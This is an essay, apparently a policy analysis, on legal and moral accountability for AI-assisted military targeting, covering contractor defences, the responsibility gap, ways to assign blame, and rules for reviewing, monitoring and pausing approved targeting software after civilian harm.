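The majority relied on *Boyle*, a 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch. Under *Boyle*, a supplier of military equipment has a defence against claims of defective design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about. The defence generally doesn't apply to a stock product or to a feature the specifications didn't address. The Court's example is an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build it.

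Learned software is much like the air conditioner. A ministry might require the program to find 90 per cent of depots, but it can't specify the parameters that separate a depot from a clinic. If the families claimed that the supplier had trained the program on too few clinics, the supplier would struggle to show that the government had ordered that choice. The defence would be even weaker for a general-purpose chatbot bought off the shelf. But if the ministry had insisted on a cut-off of 0.85 after the supplier warned against it, a claim about the cut-off should fail.

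The *Yearsley* defence also protects contractors sued for doing exactly what the government asked. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit (Manfredi, 2026, *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*). A contractor that is denied this defence before trial therefore can't appeal the ruling until the case is over. The prospect of paying for a full trial first may encourage some contractors to settle.

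The clinic families could still lose. Hencely was an American soldier hurt by a contractor's own carelessness, whereas the families' relatives died because a commander ordered a strike. *Hencely* leaves room to block claims that challenge the military's own decisions, and the supplier would argue that the families' claim challenges them. The Court also did not address the idea in *Koohi* that contractors owe no duty to the people attacked. The dissenting justices warned that trials like Hencely's would draw in commanders and secret documents, and a case about targeting software would do so even more.

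Congress could also pass a law to shield contractors or to narrow their protection, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in its summary of *Hencely*. Contractors are likely to reconsider how they price risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Those that make targeting software could usefully spend some of the money they charge for risk on measuring how often the software misidentifies clinics as depots.

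### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think courts and legal defences are only part of the problem. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they can control it and predict its behaviour. A learning machine acts on patterns that no programmer wrote and that may change in use, so he concluded that its maker and operator may both lack the control needed to deserve blame. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

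Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, the commander can't control what it chooses, and punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths, so using such weapons would be wrong. Drinkall considers this responsibility gap a core concern about decision-support software too.

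One reply is that people are responsible for choosing to rely on something they can't fully predict. An artillery officer doesn't know where each shell will land but is still to blame for firing into a crowded town. Matthias could answer that armies know how widely shells scatter, but perhaps nobody knows how a learned program will behave in a new province. Using the program there without finding out is still a choice, though, and it is worse than firing shells whose scatter is known.

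Another reply is that responsibility in armies has always been spread over many people. West calls fears of an accountability gap overblown, partly because many people handle every weapon before anyone fires it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) develops the researcher Devitt's idea of a machine that acts on delegated authority within a commander's intent. The whole military unit then answers for the result through its existing doctrine and team controls, so no single person has to supervise every action.

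That describes fairly well how armies work, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A prosecutor can't put a unit in prison, and a shared failure can easily end with no one facing consequences. The problem is older than AI, which shows only that software isn't its sole cause.

The gap argument is weakest when a person makes the final decision, as with the clinic, because the strike then depends on ordinary human choices. The commander could have refused or asked for the register. If the commander had only half a minute, someone else set that pace. Another person approved the program for rating buildings.

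No one person may be enough at fault to be guilty of a crime. Suppose the analyst skipped a check, the board didn't ask about it, the official accepted tests that included no clinics, and a clerk was late in updating the no-strike list. Each was a little careless, and together they killed nine people. Criminal law has no good way to combine four small failings into one crime, but a state can be responsible for all four. So I think responsibility can usually be assigned, even though often no individual is criminally guilty.

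### A convenient person to blame

The person who pressed "confirm" is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and protects the rest of the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that people working with AI blame themselves disproportionately for failures but share credit for successes with the team. This doesn't show whom institutions punish, but an analyst who already feels guilty may be slow to point out that the schedule left no time for checking. The same paper describes the opposite habit, "moral outsourcing", in which decision-makers use a seemingly objective recommendation to distance themselves from the result.

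Two American cases suggest that too little blame is at least as common as misplaced blame. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members, including a general, but brought no criminal charges because the attack was unintentional. The military punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. No junior operator took all the blame in either case.

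A fair rule would blame reviewers only as far as the army gave them the means to do the job. An analyst who had an hour and access to the register would be at fault for skipping the check, but if the analyst had only thirty seconds, most of the blame would belong to whoever set that limit.

### Four ways to narrow the gap

| Arrangement | After the strike on the clinic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
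| A named commander for each engagement | Investigators know at once who had to justify the strike | A name doesn't prove guilt |
| A signed approval with personal responsibility | The official must show that the tests covered this use | The official may sign whatever the staff submit |
| Administrative discipline | The army can punish the skipped check without proving a war crime | The army judges its own people |
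| Compensation without proof of fault | The families get paid without showing who made the mistake | It may do little to prevent the next strike |

Senator Schiff's bill requires **a named commander**. Blycha and colleagues propose a more general register that ties every AI system to an identified legal person, with the system's authority checked as it acts. Either would stop an organisation from claiming afterwards that nobody was in charge. But the difficulty in the clinic bombing was what the commander knew, not who the commander was, and recording a name doesn't change that. One officer's name on all sixty approvals is also little evidence of how much thought went into each.

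A signed approval makes it easier to hold an official responsible because it changes what an investigator has to prove. It is hard to prove that an official knew a program would mistake a particular clinic for a depot, but much easier to prove that the official signed a false statement that the program had been tested on clinics. The signature should therefore cover specific facts, such as the permitted task and the measured error rate, rather than a general assurance that the system is safe. The official would face a penalty for a false or careless statement, whether or not anybody died.

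Officials who could lose their careers over a bad approval, but not over a slow one, are likely to be cautious and refuse good software as well as bad. A government could reduce this problem by protecting anyone who reports the test results honestly, even if the results turn out to be misleading.

**Discipline** fits ordinary carelessness best. An army can reprimand the analyst, remove the commander or stop a promotion without proving that anyone knew about the clinic. West wants units to have set procedures for reporting, investigating and punishing misuse of AI, including breaches of rules that are stricter than the law, and to enforce these in training as well as in war. An army could then punish a skipped check even when the building did hold rockets, so discipline would depend less on luck than if it punished only the skipped checks that ended in disaster.

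Discipline can also backfire. If analysts expect punishment for every wrong nomination, they will stop reporting the ones they discover, and the engineers will lose the information they need to correct the program. It makes more sense to punish people for skipping a required check or hiding an error, but not for honest mistakes they report promptly.

**Compensation without proof of fault** is the only one of the four that directly helps the families. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would answer for the harm done by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. The same idea could apply to recommended strikes. Such compensation is different from punishing people without fault, which Scharf and Bazzy reject.

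States sometimes compensate for civilian harm already, but they treat the payments as voluntary. One of the *Koohi* judges noted that the United States had paid the estates of Flight 655's passengers while explicitly declining to admit wrongdoing. Leaving fault out makes a payment easier to agree, but it also lets a government pay without explaining what happened. A compensation scheme should therefore always run alongside an investigation.

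The *Koohi* court objected that war harms innumerable innocent people, so it makes little sense to single out the victims of negligence. A no-fault scheme partly meets this objection because it wouldn't distinguish between careful and careless mistakes, but it would still have to decide which victims to cover. It might pay the families of the nine people in the clinic, whom the army mistook for a target, but not the families of residents of the flats killed in a lawful strike on real rockets. Many people would find that hard to accept, and a generous scheme would pay both groups.

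Payments alone probably wouldn't change how armies behave. At $300,000 for each death, the deaths at the clinic would cost the ministry $2.7 million, which is very little compared with the budget of an air campaign. Payments would have more effect if they came from the budget of the programme that fielded the software, because its managers would then have a reason to add a register check.

Even if the families did not have to prove fault, they would have to show that the strike killed their relatives and that the dead were civilians. The army holds most of the evidence on both points. A workable scheme would presume that people killed in a clinic were civilians and leave it to the army to prove otherwise.

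## When should an approval be reopened or withdrawn?

A ministry should reopen an approval when the system, its data or its use no longer matches what the testers examined. It should suspend the approval when the system does more harm than the ministry assumed when approving it. Detecting a change mostly requires good records, but excess harm is much harder to detect because armed forces often don't find out whom a strike killed.

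### How an approved system changes

Suppose the ministry approved the warehouse program for one province after testers had investigated 300 of its flags. In March the supplier delivers a new version, retrained on more images. Its parameters are different, so the test results are for a program that is no longer in use. The new version may well be better on average, but even with the same error rate it can make different mistakes. Analysts who had learned that the old version confused arms depots with food wholesalers would be watching for the wrong mistake if the new one confused depots with clinics.

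A program can also get worse while its parameters stay fixed, because a drone gets a new camera, refugees move into empty warehouses, or the enemy stops unloading trucks at night. Users find new purposes for programs too, as they did when Maven went from analysing video to targeting.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, 3000.09, has some rules for reopening a weapon's approval. Changes made after a weapon passes its operational tests must be tested again, including with regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. An autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to undermine the original approval. These triggers are sensible, but the directive largely leaves out software that only advises.

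There is non-binding advice for other kinds of military AI. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) recommends that forces record a system's performance and updates throughout its life, and revalidate it before anyone repurposes or sells it.

### What should trigger a new review?

| Event | Example for the warehouse program | Reasonable response |
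|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier retrains it on more images | Rerun saved tests and investigate where the versions disagree |
| New data source | Staff add a second company's phone records | Check a sample of the flags that depend on them |
| New theatre | The army moves it to a mountain province | Test it there before use |
| New use | Analysts want it to rate family homes | Require a new approval |
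| Serious harm | A strike it recommended hits a clinic | Suspend that use and investigate |

Requiring the full test after every change would be a mistake. If the supplier updates the program every two weeks and each test uses 300 investigated buildings, the ministry would need 7,800 a year. Its staff would either keep an old version with known faults or sign off on updates without properly testing them.

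It takes less work to run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 saved buildings. If their results differ for 40, the testers look at those first. This comparison won't reveal a mistake that both versions make. The saved buildings also become less informative as engineers adjust the program to them, so the approval should still expire on a fixed date, and renewing it should require a fresh test.

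### What monitoring has to record

Pilots and cyber operators already log incidents and system performance, and Persi Paoli and Afina want the same for military AI. Several of the 2026 bills in Congress require incident reports, and the drafts of the defence bill would set up programmes to collect them. But Just Security points out that most of the proposals focus on technical failures and operational incidents, and few require reports of civilian harm or overreliance on the software. Under such a scheme, the warehouse program might trigger a report if it crashed for an hour, but not if it ran normally and nominated a food store as a target.

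So the army also needs a civilian-harm assessment after each strike, or at least after a random sample of strikes, to establish who was in the building and how the building was being used.

Near misses are easier to collect than mistakes that get through. Suppose the system nominates a warehouse as a target, and an analyst finds in the business register that it holds food and rejects the nomination. Nobody is hurt, so nothing prompts a report, but the engineers need to know about the mistake as much as if the warehouse had been bombed. If reviewers catch four out of five wrong nominations, the army has four near misses to learn from for every mistake that gets through.

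A falling number of near misses is ambiguous, though. The program may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped opening the register.

### Six errors in 200 uses

Suppose the ministry approved the program on the assumption that 1 per cent of its nominations would be wrong. In 200 uses it should expect about two errors. The army finds six. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* errors is

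P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 200. Adding up the chances of zero to five errors gives 98.4 per cent. Six or more would therefore happen by luck only 1.6 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to reopen the approval.

If the army finds only half of all errors, six known errors suggest about twelve in total, a rate of 6 per cent. The danger is greater when there are too few known errors to raise concern. Three known errors would suggest about six in total, a rate of 3 per cent, but they would look compatible with the approval because a program with a 1 per cent error rate makes three or more errors in about a third of such batches.

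| True error rate | Share of errors found | Chance of finding at least six in 200 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 1.6% |
| 3% | All | 56% |
| 3% | Half | 8% |

A program with three times the approved error rate would thus usually not set off a trigger of six detected errors. The ministry could lower the trigger to four. If it finds half the errors, a program that meets its 1 per cent limit would still set off the trigger less than 2 per cent of the time, and the chance of catching the worse program would rise from 8 to 35 per cent. This only makes sense if the ministry knows that it is finding about half the errors.

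If it were finding every error, a trigger of four would go off in 14 per cent of batches even when the program performed exactly as approved. A force handling 1,000 nominations a day would get a false alarm about every day and a half, and commanders would soon ignore the alarms. At that pace, even the trigger of six would give a false alarm roughly every two weeks, so crossing it should start a quick investigation rather than an automatic shutdown.

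An army can estimate what share of its mistaken strikes it finds by comparing its list with one compiled independently. Say the army has confirmed 30 such strikes, an outside group has confirmed 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The army found 20 of the group's 40, so it probably finds about half, which puts the real total near 60. If both lists draw on the same news reports, they will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low.

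### Harms that nobody counts

A satellite image of a collapsed roof doesn't show how many people were under it. Relatives may bury the dead within a day, and staff may dismiss local reports because the enemy has reasons to make false ones. In 2017 the reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, based on visits to nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq. That was more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. A reported error rate of 1 per cent would mean very little if the count of civilian deaths behind it were that incomplete.

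The American count of civilian deaths in Yemen in 2025 is better than nothing, but it has gaps too. *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen in 2025* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a Pentagon review used intelligence, imagery and open sources to attribute 153 civilian deaths to three strikes that April. *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (DeCamp, 2026) compares this with the Yemen Data Project's figure of at least 238. The review concentrated on those three strikes, so some of the difference may come from others, and the higher count may not be exact either.

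A count also depends on whom the military regards as a civilian. The Pentagon's total for 2025 left out everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The Pentagon suspected those people of drug trafficking, but Just Security counts them as civilians and says the strikes had killed more than 200 by mid-2026. The food packers in the warehouse could be left out in the same way. If the army still believes it hit an arms depot, it will record them as enemy dead and the program's error as a success.

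In May 2026 the American commander of the Iran war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). If that is right, we can infer almost nothing about how often Maven's recommendations were wrong from the number of errors the military has confirmed in Iran.

### The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan

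The Pentagon had begun to build the means of checking. In August 2022 it published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, evaluated its progress on the plan.

The plan put specialist staff into the military's commands and led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and analysis. It revived training for "red teams", whose job includes challenging a target's identification before a strike. It also started a shared database with a standard form for incidents. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Some of the delay was the Pentagon's own fault, since the steering committee took until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for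 which actions.

The Army then stopped funding the database, which had been on track for first use in October 2025, and the steering committee stopped meeting. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Center went from 40 people to nine during 2025 and that officials said it couldn't investigate the bombing of the school in Minab. The Center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant could help nine people read more reports, but if it is given only the imagery used to choose the target, it may repeat the original mistake.

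Across the Pentagon, the programme shrank from just under 200 people to around two dozen, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which had only one such person left when the Iran war began, had said it needed at least nine of its original 16. (ProPublica earlier gave the original number as ten, and reported that the command refilled a handful of posts to help with the war.)

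Most of the framework remains formally in place. Federal law still requires a civilian-casualty policy and a working Center, though the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the Center requirement. The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its own policy, while the Joint Staff maintained that it still met its statutory duties. A House Democrat told the Army that it was "in violation of the law right now", Army Times reports. In April 2026 the under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff.

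Losing the database may hurt approvals most, because the Pentagon can hire investigators again but can't easily reconstruct incidents from 2025 and 2026 that nobody recorded in a comparable form.

### Did the plan tie commanders' hands?

In an article published by the Federalist Society, critics argue that commanders had always weighed civilian harm, and that the plan took this judgement away from them by imposing policies stricter than the law. Their main example is a 2023 instruction that tells commanders to consider alternatives to an attack that risks civilian harm "even when the attack would be lawful". They also say the Pentagon gave no support for its claim that protecting civilians makes operations more effective.

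There is some evidence that commanders used such judgement without the plan. Houston Cantwell, a retired general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about flying over a convoy under fire in an Afghan town in 2010. The rules allowed bombing the buildings the fire was coming from, but Cantwell and a wingman held back because civilians were nearby. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later.

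The supporters' best reply comes from the commanders. Defense One reports that in early 2025 Hegseth offered them three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the first, and the other two, who ran the nuclear and cyber commands, asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification". Officers who felt that the programme was stopping them from fighting could easily have chosen to abolish it, although people do tend to defend their own staff. CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, also notes that work on the 2023 instruction began under the first Trump administration.

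An instruction to consider alternatives leaves the decision with the commander, but it may still discourage lawful strikes if officers expect an investigation whenever they reject an alternative. Neither side has measured how many lawful strikes the plan prevented or how many lives it saved, and the cuts came before it had run long enough to tell. But the complaint that the plan restricts commanders is about decisions before a strike. It is not a reason to stop counting the dead afterwards, because the count doesn't limit the commander's choice.

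### A stop rule

Some software companies give a service an "error budget". Once failures exceed an agreed level, engineers release nothing new until they have understood and fixed the problem. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that Congress adopt something similar for targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger three things:

- a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions
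- an independent review of the data and the approval process
- a public explanation of the system's role

An approval could be reopened before anyone had proved that a strike was a crime or that the software caused it. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon instead made Maven a "program of record", which secures long-term funding, while it was still investigating.

The armed forces already accept pauses of this kind for aircraft. On 12 August 2026, an Apache helicopter crashed near Fort Hood, Texas, killing two soldiers. Two days later, the Army halted Apache training flights until it better understood the cause (U.S. Army, *Army Orders Temporary Apache Stand-Down Following Fatal Fort Hood Crash*, 2026). Flights resumed on 19 August after a review of safety procedures, while the accident was still under investigation (U.S. Army, *Army resumes AH-64 Apache flight training operations*, 2026).

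That May, the Air Force set a clearer condition for ending a pause in flights of its T-38 training jets. Engineers first settled an inspection procedure, and aircraft would return to flying once inspected (U.S. Air Force, *T-38 Talon fleet return to flying status*, 2026).

These cases show that a force can stop using equipment before it knows what went wrong, and that a pause can be short. They don't show that a force would do this in battle, because the Apache order covered only training. Inspecting T-38s one by one can reveal which have a cracked part, but every copy of an AI model has the same flaw, so engineers have to correct the model or restrict its use, then test it again. An army also can't overlook a crash that kills its own crew, but it can easily fail to notice that it bombed a food store.

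### Could an enemy exploit the pause?

An automatic pause would give an enemy an incentive to trigger it. Fighters could store rockets under a school and wait for a strike that kills children, so that the other side loses its fastest targeting software. They could also fabricate evidence of such a strike. Critics already make a similar argument that strict limits on civilian harm encourage the use of human shields. The danger is real if the rule is broad. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so suspending the whole platform would have slowed the entire campaign, including attacks on missile launchers that threatened other civilians.

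A narrower rule would benefit the enemy much less. It could suspend only the function involved, such as nominating buildings from old records, while staff continued the work by hand and the rest of the platform kept running. This would slow operations for a few days without giving the enemy a safe place to hide.

The trigger should also depend on whether the program misidentified the target, not on the death toll alone. If rockets really were under the school, the program identified a military objective correctly. The strike might still be disproportionate, and investigators should examine it, but pausing the program's nominations wouldn't fix that. If there were no rockets, the enemy isn't responsible for the error unless it deliberately caused it by deception. In that case a pause is even more justified, because the enemy can use the same deception to get another school nominated.

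The rule's worst side effect may be that it gives the army's own officers a reason not to confirm mistakes, because their headquarters could lose its best software if they did. People outside the targeting command should therefore decide whether to pause the software's use, and they should be able to act on evidence from journalists, aid workers and groups that track civilian deaths. A few days would normally be enough to check whether a report is credible and which function was involved.

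A commander under rocket fire may still need the software before the audit is finished. The rule could let a named senior officer resume a particular use by giving written reasons, but require a second source for every nomination until the audit ends. The audit and the public account would go ahead regardless.
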